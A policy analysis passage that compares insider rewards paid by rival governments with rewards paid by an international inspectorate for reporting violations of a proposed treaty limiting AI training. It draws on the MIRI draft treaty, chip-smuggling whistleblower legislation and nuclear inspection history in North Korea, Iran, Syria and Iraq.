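# Paying insiders to report violations of an AI treaty: national bounties compared with rewards from an international inspectorate

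## What an AI treaty would need from insiders, and who might pay them

If states agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), each would want to know whether the others were complying. Satellites and counts of computer chips would provide some of the evidence, and people who work inside AI programs could provide more. Some researchers on AI governance have suggested paying these insiders for information. An insider here means anyone whose work gives them knowledge of an AI program, such as a researcher, data center technician, supplier or official.

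Suppose a cloud computing company in a state that has signed such a treaty sends an engineer to repair a cooling fault at a site she has never heard of. She finds several hundred AI chips being used for a training run larger than the treaty permits, in a building her government has not declared. If she decides to tell someone, she could go to a rival government or to the inspectorate, the international body that checks whether states comply with the treaty. Either may have offered money for this kind of information.

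A national bounty is a reward that one government offers to people inside another state's AI program for information about it. An inspectorate reward is one that the treaty body pays on the same terms in every member state. A government could also offer an own-citizen reward, paying its own people to report its violations to the inspectorate. An engineer has the same information whoever pays her, but the payer affects who can act on it and whether the target state (the state whose insiders receive the offer) regards her as a witness or a spy.

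### What chip counts and satellites would miss

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates what states might limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training, the long computation that gives an AI model its abilities, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods would let violators do more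 with the same chips.

A violation of these limits could be physically small. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations. By the same arithmetic, roughly 400 of them could reach the prohibited level in a month at full speed. At 50 percent efficiency, it would take roughly 800. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organization RAND, describes that efficiency as common. The paper deals with the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is a larger operation than the engineer's site.

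Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onward and relying less on searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas a covert data center may be hard to find. But inspectors would also have to account for chips that buyers already own, and smugglers could divert new ones. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a cheating state might spread one training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues think that a data center would be hard to spot in satellite images if it were underwater or otherwise carefully hidden.

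Even when outsiders know about a building, they can tell little about the computation inside it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states lack reliable, detailed knowledge of what other states compute. Satellite imagery and intelligence operations can show broadly what a rival has invested in chips and power, but little more. Monitoring devices in or beside the chips could in principle provide the missing detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until research has advanced a good deal.

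An engineer who has been inside a secret facility knows where the chips are and may know what they are being used for. Hiding a facility can also add to the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds underwater to escape satellites. It may have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, and that firm's staff become possible sources. An insider's report would also give a state or the inspectorate the specific information it needs to request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The right to request one is of little use without a lead on where to look.

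### Three ways of learning from people

Baker and colleagues distinguish three channels through which a treaty could draw on the people involved in AI.

| Channel | How it would work | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately and within a narrow scope; the program protects them and gives them reasons to come forward | Relatively simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
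| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff, whose answers may expose inconsistencies | Relatively simple, with precedents | Success depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected |
| National intelligence activities | A state's agencies collect information from people, computer networks and intercepted signals | Precedents exist, and one state may be able to act alone | More adversarial; third parties cannot easily check the findings; effectiveness unclear |

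Baker and colleagues include financial rewards in whistleblower programs, and a reward from an inspectorate fits easily in that category. They have in mind a formal, cooperative program that the inspected state agrees to and supports, for instance by sending staff on routine visits to the inspectors.

A national bounty is harder to classify. Like a whistleblower program, it invites people to come forward and pays them. Baker and colleagues allow that a whistleblower program could run without the consent of the state under inspection, though it would lose the practices that depend on consent. But for the government that pays it, a bounty is a form of human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people, usually in secret, rather than from satellites or intercepted signals. It therefore belongs mainly in the bottom row of the table and shares that row's drawbacks. If the United States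 paid a Chinese engineer and then announced that it had located a hidden data center, Brazil would have only the American account to rely on until an inspector entered the site. The advantage is that the United States would not have needed China's permission to seek the information.

Baker and colleagues advise against letting an inspectorate run secret sources of its own, because an international agency with authority to spy would expose every member to a new intelligence risk, whereas states already spy on one another. An inspectorate's rewards would therefore have to stay within limits that states had accepted. One such limit is that a report contain only facts that show a violation, and no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code or other secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors and the state under inspection agree in advance on what staff may reveal.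 A national bounty would have no such agreement behind it, and the government paying it would often have commercial and military reasons to want the secrets as well.

Interviews need no reward, since they rely on people revealing a violation without meaning to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a clear precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

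It is uncertain how well any of this would work against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, partly because the precedents are strong. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both unclear, and their caution looks better founded. Many of the precedents for paid reporting come from domestic regulation, where an employee reports a company to a government that wants the information. Under an AI treaty, the violator may be the government itself. It could confine the work to a few vetted people and have its counterintelligence service watch them for leaks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) makes the more modest claim that an international program could make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. That would hold even if few people ever reported, so long as governments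 believed that someone might.

### Article X of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has two versions, a treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Article X covers insiders and inspections in both, but the differences between the versions would matter a great deal to the engineer.

*Article X* on the website If Anyone Builds It protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and others who in good faith provide credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations. It also protects family members and close associates who are at risk. States must prevent all retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and a state that mistreats a whistleblower violates the treaty. A confidentiality agreement cannot bind someone who makes a protected report. The inspectorate, which this text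 calls the ISIA, must maintain secure channels that people can use anonymously, and states must set up domestic channels that connect with them. States must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit.

The precedents for asylum come from the Cold War and its aftermath, and they are a slightly awkward fit for an impartial inspectorate. Scher and colleagues cite the American CIA Act of 1949, which allowed up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, to settle in the United States if this served national security or the intelligence mission. Under the Act, one government rewarded people who were useful to it, which is closer to a national bounty than to anything an international body has done.

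Under the website text, a person qualifies for protection by giving information to "the ISIA or a Party", and a Party is any member state. The engineer could therefore go to the rival government and keep the treaty's protection, provided that she acted in good faith. The drafters do not say whether someone who answers an advertisement for money acts in good faith, and her own government would certainly raise the question. The article also establishes "incentives" for people who report violations but does not specify any payment. In their commentary on the paper's version, Scher and colleagues write that states could compensate legitimate whistleblowers, but that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They do not distinguish there between payment from a rival state and payment from an inspectorate.

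Article X bars states from interfering with one another's national technical means, an arms control term for a state's own monitoring tools. Scher and colleagues define these to include satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and other remote-sensing capabilities, but do not list human intelligence. On that definition, a target state would have to leave a rival's satellites alone but could pursue the officers who ran a bounty on its territory. The insider who took the money might still claim protection under the treaty as a whistleblower.

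A report matters most if it leads to an inspection, and the two versions differ on inspections. Under the website text, a majority of the treaty's Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection. The state concerned must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. A state can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the Council changes the number.

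The paper keeps the 24 hours and the limit of 20, but it requires consensus where the website text requires a majority. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise describes its decisions as unanimous. Each country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. If the engineer worked in either one, the inspectorate could not send anyone to the site she reported until her own government agreed. The other government could learn something from a refusal, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could count such uncooperativeness as a violation. Even so, the response would be left largely to that other government. Article XII of the paper lets a state with credible evidence of a serious violation take protective action, including cyber or military operations as a last resort, so an insider's report of a hidden data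 center could lead to an attack on it.

The two texts also treat confidentiality differently. In the paper, the inspectorate (there the Coalition Technical Body) must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. It must also protect reporters' identities and disclose a name only when strictly necessary. These duties are hard to reconcile. If only a dozen people had ever entered the hidden site, the content of a report could identify the engineer to her own government even without her name. The website text limits sharing in at least one case. Under *Article IV* on If Anyone Builds It, the inspectorate keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The inspectorate also conducts interviews under *Article IX* on If Anyone Builds It. In the paper, American and Chinese officials conduct them, and the researcher's home state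 may sit in.

National bounties and inspectorate rewards therefore differ more under the website text, where an inspectorate reward would buy information for a body that can act by majority vote. Under the paper's rules, the information would go to Washington and Beijing together, and one of them might be the violator.

### Where things stood in late 2026

All of this remains a proposal. In July 2026, the proceedings version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) still said that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. Diplomacy has since moved only a little in this direction. On 26 September, Xinhua reported that China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents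 (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the agreement includes no limit on training and no inspections.

On 17 November, when the talks were still due, EconoTimes reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). MIRI's summary sketches a path to a treaty in which channels between officials come early, before the two countries start to negotiate verifiable limits.

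Some domestic laws do pay people to report violations. Baker and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips help bring about and awarded some $600 million in 2023. For AI, Scher and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which extends existing whistleblower protections against retaliation to people who report infringements of the act but does not offer them a reward.

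An international inspectorate can't pay rewards until a treaty creates it, but a government could pay a national bounty to people inside a rival's AI program today. If it paid them through an intelligence service, it would have good reason to keep the payments secret, so the lack of a public offer would not show that nobody is paying.

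## The case for national bounties

Five arguments support a national bounty: it does not have to wait for a treaty, it needs no consent from the target state, it does not depend on votes in an international council, a large government can pay and protect people on a scale an international agency cannot match, and it may add little provocation because states already spy on one another.

These arguments come from separate sources. Baker and colleagues support national intelligence as one layer of verification, partly because it may work without the target state's cooperation. Harack and colleagues also value methods that need no cooperation, though they consider them "of limited use" for checking computations. American policy researchers have argued for paying people, including foreigners, who report smuggled AI chips. None of them proposes paying a rival's AI developers to report violations,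 so applying their arguments to that case is an extrapolation.

### Acting alone

A cheating government could obstruct a formal whistleblower program, but a bounty requires only that an insider hear of the offer and find a safe way to answer it. Many people might do so, at least in commercial AI. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers' lists probably leave out many others who could report something, such as the people who build and maintain data centers. A secret project would employ fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number further.

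For some violations, a government might not need to advertise a bounty. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices inside chips would probably need hardware security specialists, and there are few of them. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Baker and colleagues suggest that whoever verifies a treaty could identify most of the leading specialists and give each a chance to report. An intelligence service could try the same with a rival's specialists, although it would be approaching people who had not come forward.

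A government can offer a bounty to get insiders to report details that satellites cannot show. But an engineer's report would be one person's account, so the government would still need a way to check it.

A national bounty could be useful before a treaty exists and in countries that never join one. Before a treaty, there would be no violations to report, but a bounty could help a government learn where a rival's chips are and later check the rival's declaration against that information. If a company moved its chips to a state outside the treaty, the inspectorate would have no right to inspect them there, but a foreign government could still pay someone at the site for information. However, a state that never joined the treaty has not broken it, so paying its engineers might give useful warning but would be ordinary espionage rather than verification.

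A government can offer and pay a national bounty without a council vote. If the council later blocked an inspection, the government would still have the information and could confront the target state privately, publish what it knew or impose sanctions. Baker and colleagues think that countries with weak intelligence services could benefit too. In a treaty that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. This seems right for a serious violation by either rival, but it is less convincing for a violation by an American or Chinese ally, which the ally's patron might prefer to overlook.

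### What a large government can offer

Governments already pay informants large sums. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had awarded more than $2.2 billion since its program began. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the brokerage Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. The United States also pays people abroad, for example through the State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which offers rewards for information on terrorism and other threats.

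An engineer who reports a violation may care less about money than about getting her family out of the country. A large government can offer them visas, safe houses and a place to resettle. An international agency has no territory and would have to ask a member state to take them in. A treaty that obliges states to offer asylum to people who report violations, as the website version of the MIRI draft does, would reduce the government's advantage, but only once it took effect.

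The argument that states already spy is harder to assess, but it supports secret payments better than an advertised bounty. Baker and colleagues are writing about espionage in general and do not claim that a public reward would be harmless. Governments can often ignore quiet recruitment by a rival because neither side wants to discuss it. They would find it harder to ignore an open offer to every employee of a national AI program.

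### The proposed reward for tips about smuggled chips

The closest scheme in AI policy is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress to combat chip smuggling. It would reward people who report violations of American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. People whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, even if they were not American citizens.

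The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, supports the bill. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, foreigners need to be eligible for rewards because most export violations happen abroad. In 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people over the smuggling of AI servers worth $390 million. The rewards could be very large, since the Commerce Department can impose fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, and IAPS calculates that whoever exposed the case could have earned $300 million. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security and American Compass have also recommended a reward program for reporting export violations, as has the US-China Commission, which advises Congress.

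The bill has broad support but was not law by the summer of 2026. A House committee voted 43 to 1 for the House version on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 20 May and sent it to the House, where wtfvote.us lists it as "held at the desk". In *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, the sponsors announced the Senate vote and said that they still needed the House to act. Representative Thomas Kean then tried to attach the text to the annual defense bill through an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed with the House Rules Committee. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Sen. Banks, named three chip bills likely to enter the Senate's defense bill but did not name this one.

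The scheme could reach some of the same people as a bounty on a rival's AI program. If the engineer's site is in China and smugglers supplied its chips, she could report the smuggling, and the United States would also learn about the data center. The U.S. Congress text excludes individuals on American sanctions and export blacklists, but not everyone who works for a blacklisted company. It generally bars rewards for information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, but that rule does not mention foreign law, so she could apparently collect a reward even if she had broken Chinese secrecy rules.

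But the bill would pay her for evidence that someone had broken American law, and developers in China who train a large model on legally acquired chips have not broken it, even if a future treaty would prohibit the training. IAPS acknowledges that the Commerce Department has trouble penalizing companies with no presence in the United States, and that people have little reason to report violations if no fine will follow. A foreign government is even less likely to pay a fine, so Congress would have to fund a treaty bounty directly. IAPS considers staged violations unlikely under the bill because every reward comes out of a penalty that the wrongdoer has paid. A bounty funded by Congress would lack that safeguard.

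The bill also excludes information that an official asked for. Intelligence officers usually ask for information, and they may send a source back for more. A national bounty could adopt this rule and pay only for what insiders volunteer. That would make the engineer look more like a witness and less like an agent, but it would prevent the government from asking her obvious follow-up questions, such as when the training run will end.

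### From the offer to an inspection

Suppose a treaty is in force and the United States advertises a reward for evidence of undeclared training runs. The engineer in China would first have to learn about the reward. The chip bill would require a public website for reports and a plan to publicize the program, but China blocks many foreign websites, and looking for this one could draw the attention of its counterintelligence service. The bill would also let people report anonymously through a lawyer, which is a useful protection in the United States, but the engineer might endanger herself by telling a lawyer in China.

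If the insider makes contact safely, the agency has to decide whether to believe her. A large state can judge this better than an inspectorate because it can compare her account with satellite images, intercepted messages and records of chip sales. Speed is a more serious problem. The U.S. Congress bill gives the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a report is credible before a formal investigation begins. About 800 H100 chips could finish a prohibited training run in 30 days, so an agency that kept to the bill's timetable might confirm the violation only after the model was finished.

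Payment could take much longer. The Merrill Lynch insiders received their awards two years after the company settled, and Grunewald warns that slow decisions have made other reward programs less effective. The chip bill ties payment to a fine, but a bounty would need a different test. If the agency paid only after inspectors confirmed the report, the target state could block payment by keeping the inspectors out. If it paid after its own checks, it would sometimes pay for fabricated reports. In either case, the agency would probably want to know who the insider was, and the chip bill allows the Commerce Department to require this before it pays an award.

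The greatest weakness of a national bounty is that it does not require the paying government to tell the inspectorate what it has learned. The government may have a good reason to stay silent if any disclosure would point to the engineer. It may also want her to stay in her job and report on the model's abilities, or prefer to use the information as leverage in a trade dispute. A government with an undeclared project of its own might not want to encourage inspections at all. Even the chip bill lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to share information that could identify a source. The Secretary may pass it to American security agencies or foreign law enforcement, but the bill does not list an international inspectorate as a recipient.

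If the United States kept an insider's report to itself, the report would help it judge whether China was complying, but other members of the treaty might go on believing that everyone was. The possibility of such reports could still deter China from cheating, but a government that promoted a bounty as a contribution to verification would have to commit in advance to sharing the results.

If the government does share the tip, it must provide enough evidence to justify a challenge inspection without revealing the source. Removing the details that identify the engineer may also remove those that make her account believable. Baker and colleagues suggest that, when evidence is ambiguous, the verifying side could first ask for clarification and then investigate the facility more closely. With an insider's tip, asking first may be riskier, because a question about a particular building would warn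 a violator that someone had talked and give it time to move the chips. The government would do better to request the inspection at once, but it would then need the council's approval, so at this point the bounty would no longer be independent of votes.

### What national agencies told nuclear inspectors

The main historical support for national bounties comes from nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies. The best-known cases show that governments can supply inspectors with such information, but provide little evidence that rewards produced it.

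In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples suggested several operations, and American satellite images showed two sites where the country might have hidden the waste. The IAEA showed the images to its governing board in February 1993 and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence came from laboratories and satellites, with no known payment to an insider. Inspectors had established that the declaration was false, but they did not get the special inspection that might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

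The exposure of Iran's nuclear program in August 2002 probably did depend on people with inside knowledge. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group credited its own sources in the country, but some later accounts suggest that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Neither version involves an advertised reward. Because the announcement was public, no government could keep the allegation to itself. The head of the IAEA saw centrifuges for enriching uranium at Natanz in February 2003, and that June the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities as its agreement required.

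A government may act on information before sharing it with inspectors, as happened in Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States did not give the IAEA its intelligence on the site, including photographs from inside, until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. But they had no chance to see it intact, because the governments that knew about it did not tell the agency until after the bombing.

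The closest example of what a bounty is meant to achieve comes from Iraq in 1991. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about a secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors working with American intelligence then photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a site. But the engineer came forward after his country's defeat, apparently without a public offer of a reward, and the inspectors had unusually strong powers under the ceasefire.

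Speed would probably matter more to AI inspectors than it did to nuclear inspectors. In Syria, traces of uranium survived both the bombing and the cleanup. A training run leaves no comparable traces in the building, and its operators could copy the finished model onto storage drives and move the chips elsewhere. If the American government held back the engineer's report for seven months, as it did with its intelligence on Syria after the bombing, inspectors might find only an empty hall with a large power supply.

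## The case for rewards run by the inspectorate

With an inspectorate reward, the engineer would report directly to the people who could ask to see the hall, and no government would decide whether to pass the report on. Because states would have accepted the arrangement when they joined, the treaty could also require them to let their staff meet inspectors in private, which no national bounty could do. But an international body would have to raise the money, get it to people whose own government might be looking for them, and stop member states from using the inspectorate to spy, which UN inspectors in Iraq failed to do in the 1990s.

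### Disarmament plans since 1958

The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed revising the UN Charter to bring about general disarmament under a UN Inspection Service. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, quotes the relevant clauses from the 1960 edition. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to the Inspection Service immediately. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalize them. The clauses left the size of the rewards and the test for earning one to those rules.

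Also in 1958, the Columbia University engineering professor Seymour Melman, in *Inspection for Disarmament*, examined how inspectors could detect secret weapons production. He estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate one of the world's largest countries, would take 40,000 to 80,000 years of labor. A cheating government would therefore need many thousands of people, any one of whom could expose it. Melman proposed "inspection by the people", which did not include payment. Citizens would have a legal duty to report violations, and the inspectorate would automatically protect those who did, if necessary by helping them move abroad. It would also use radio, television and newspapers to tell the public what to look for, such as machine parts made to unusual precision.

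Melman's argument from numbers applies only partly to AI. Leading AI models have hundreds of named contributors, but a hidden training run on 400 to 800 chips would need far fewer people than a missile force. Melman also doubted his plan would work in the Soviet sphere, where people could not safely dissent. He thought inspectors there would have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring.

Melman wanted proof that reports could get through. Inspectors would constantly mail test letters from all over a country to the inspectorate's public address, using inks, papers and glues that would show tampering. If letters disappeared or arrived opened, the inspectorate would know that someone was interfering. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, preferred this to more intrusive ideas, such as giving every household a radio tuned to the inspectorate. An inspectorate for an AI treaty could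 send electronic test reports from inside each member state. But a government could read every message, pass the test by letting them all through, and then arrest insiders who had sent real reports.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft that Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations in 2007, put many of these ideas into treaty language. It requires people to report violations to the treaty's agency even if secrecy laws or employment contracts forbid it. Governments may not arrest or prosecute them for reporting, and every other member state must offer them asylum if they are in danger at home. The payment clause is more tentative. It is in square brackets, which mark wording that is still open. It would let the agency's Executive Council "decide to award monetary compensation" for important information, but it sets no amount and gives nobody a right to be paid.

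States have not put these plans into practice. Interest faded in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave verification a new focus (Bansak 2012). A clause to protect citizens who report violations was proposed during the negotiation of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) kept the idea's name but excluded "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". Satellites are less able to replace insiders in verifying an AI treaty, because images of a data center do not show what its chips are computing. Article X of the MIRI draft revives much of the older plans, including asylum and secure channels.

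### What a state's consent would allow

For AI, Baker and colleagues describe what a cooperating state could permit. They propose meetings in person, because ordinary tools for private communication on the internet do not protect someone whom the government is filming or whose computer it has compromised. The inspectorate would secure a building near an AI developer's offices, and the state would periodically send relevant staff there for private talks of equal length. An engineer who reported something would therefore not stand out from colleagues who had nothing to report.

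Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest companies. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on the most relevant people. A violator could then leave people off the list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the list with publications and social media, check that visitors know what their jobs require, and ask whether a team is a normal size. An impostor could also use the visit to reveal the deception.

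Some employees may have evidence of a violation without knowing it. A researcher who spent March training a model on a thousand chips might be unaware that her employer had declared them idle. Baker and colleagues would let employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. The developer would load one computer with information such as its training code and a record of how it divided computing power among projects, and an employee would read the relevant entries. While the employee read, a representative of each side would supervise from where neither could see the screen or keyboard, so the inspectors would not see the code and the employer would not see what the employee had looked at. The inspectorate would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the files, to confirm that the developer had made the same claims elsewhere.

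Limited disclosure would also be easier to enforce. The two sides would agree on what inspectors could ask and what employees could reveal, so employees could tell their government if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

These visits might well reach the engineer who repaired the cooling system. She works for an ordinary cloud company, which would probably be on the inspectorate's list, and she went to the hidden site only once. Full-time staff at the hidden site would be harder to reach, because a government that conceals a building is unlikely to declare who works in it.

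A state would give its consent when it joined the treaty, perhaps intending to comply, but the inspectorate would need that consent most after the state had begun to cheat. The government might then cancel the visits and blame a security scare. The inspectorate would at least notice the cancellation, as it would notice Melman's missing letters, whereas an intelligence service that loses touch with a source may never learn why.

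### Who would pay

Regular contributions from member states would be the simplest source of money for rewards. Under the Model Convention, states fund the agency, and a member that falls two years behind generally loses its vote. The budget has a separate chapter for verification, which could include a reward fund. The fund would not have to be large by government standards. A violator would spend about $25 million on 800 H100 chips at 2025 prices, so a fixed reward of $5 million would equal a fifth of that. But the largest contributors might also be the most likely suspects. If the United States and China provided most of the money, either could withhold its share after an embarrassing report, unless members had paid several years in advance.

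Fine-insured bounties would take the money from violators instead. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the system for ordinary crime: whoever exposes an offender collects the offender's fine, and compulsory insurance ensures that offenders can pay. Insurers would have a reason to watch their clients and charge risky ones more. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies the idea to AI development, and Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* describes how it could work across borders through a treaty, a coalition of technologically advanced countries or a single superpower. In the last case, the United States would fine foreigners for prohibited AI work wherever they did it and give the money to whoever reported them. That would be a form of national bounty paid by violators rather than taxpayers.

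This system fits people and companies better than governments. Extinction Bounties proposes jail in place of the rest of the fine for offenders who cannot pay after exhausting every other option, but nobody can jail a state. A treaty might fine a company that trained a prohibited model on its government's orders, but that government would control the local courts and could reimburse the company. Private insurers could not easily price the risk, since they would have no right to inspect a secret state program.

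The UN has made a state pay before, though in unusual circumstances. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue to compensate the victims, and by 2022 Iraq had paid $52.4 billion. But Iraq had lost a war, and for years it needed the Council's permission to sell its oil. The Council could not do this to the United States or China, because each can veto its decisions.

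A deposit looks more practical. Each state would place money with the inspectorate when it joined and lose some of it after a confirmed violation. Unlike Leo Szilard's 1961 plan, in which the accused government would pay the informant, this would not depend on a violator paying after it was exposed. States would probably still argue about whether a violation had occurred, so the inspectorate could pay the engineer from its regular fund and recover the money from the deposit later.

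### From a claim to a payment

Anyone with inside knowledge in a member state could be eligible, including suppliers and officials. People who took part in the violation are a harder case, because they often know the most. The Model Convention would let its agency spare them punishment if they confessed before it learned of the violation from someone else. The agency would consider how serious the violation was and whether the harm was reversible. An AI inspectorate could follow this rule for engineers and also pay them, while refusing to pay the officials who gave the orders. It would also have to exclude intelligence officers, who might otherwise use the reward office to pass on their agencies' information as though it came from an ordinary employee.

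Under the Model Convention, a council of 44 states, including every nuclear-armed member, decides on payment, and a decision needs at least 30 votes. That would be a poor way to handle a secret claim, particularly if one of the 44 were the violator. A small panel of the inspectorate's permanent staff could judge the evidence against a published standard without seeing the claimant's name.

The panel would also have to handle mistaken and malicious reports. Portnoy was somewhat encouraged by the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications by 1970 and rejected about 95 percent without asking the accused government for comment. For arms control, however, he proposed sending reports about one country to a rival power, which would use its own intelligence to identify those that deserved attention. The inspectorate would benefit from the rival's satellites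 and spies, but it would be giving the engineer's account to the government she had chosen not to approach. It could instead ask several states for images of a large region without revealing which building it was interested in.

Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm an allegation, since rewards might otherwise encourage false ones, as Rotblat also feared. As with a national bounty, a violator could then block payment by keeping inspectors out. To avoid this, the inspectorate could pay a modest amount once the panel had found a report specific and credible, and the rest if inspectors confirmed it or the state refused to let them in. A refusal would count only for claims the panel had already accepted, so nobody could collect the full reward just by naming a military base that any government would keep closed.

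Paying someone who must stay anonymous is harder. Rotblat would have the inspectorate disregard anonymous reports, while Baker and colleagues want to make them possible. Private visits would allow a compromise in which only one officer knew the engineer's identity and everyone else knew her by a number. The officer could give her a code to memorize, and the inspectorate could hold the money until she used it. She might have to wait for years, because an engineer who suddenly bought an expensive house would attract attention. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward against a hostile government's wishes. His doubt seems justified for payments inside the country, so the reward would appeal most to people who expected to leave or had relatives abroad.

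Only states can grant asylum, so a treaty could list countries that had agreed in advance to accept whistleblowers and their families quickly, preferably countries without large AI programs. An engineer who moved to Uruguay would look less like a defector than one who moved to the United States. Her government could still stop her from leaving by taking her family's passports. The inspectorate might make it less obvious that anyone had reported, for example by inspecting several sites at about the same time. But under the MIRI draft, each visit could count toward the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year.

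### How the United States used inspectors in Iraq

These protections would do little if governments could get at the inspectorate's information. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, depended heavily on governments, which lent it experts and often continued to pay them. The United States also provided a spy plane. Some intelligence work served the commission itself, such as when inspectors intercepted the communications of Iraqi security units, with help from foreign intelligence agencies, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons.

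The United States also used the commission for its own purposes. In January 1999, American officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, and the newspaper's sources said the commission did not know about it. Rolf Ekéus, who had led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had sought information outside the commission's mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements. Because American officials and the commission's former head both gave such accounts, it is reasonable to treat the spying as established.

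It is less certain how the United States used the information. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and the former inspector Scott Ritter alleged that information gathered through the inspections helped them choose targets. The targets included Iraqi security organizations that the inspectors had studied, which fits his allegation but does not prove it. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, often while obstructing legitimate searches, and the newspaper reports showed that it had been partly right. UNSCOM never resumed its inspections after the bombing.

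### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

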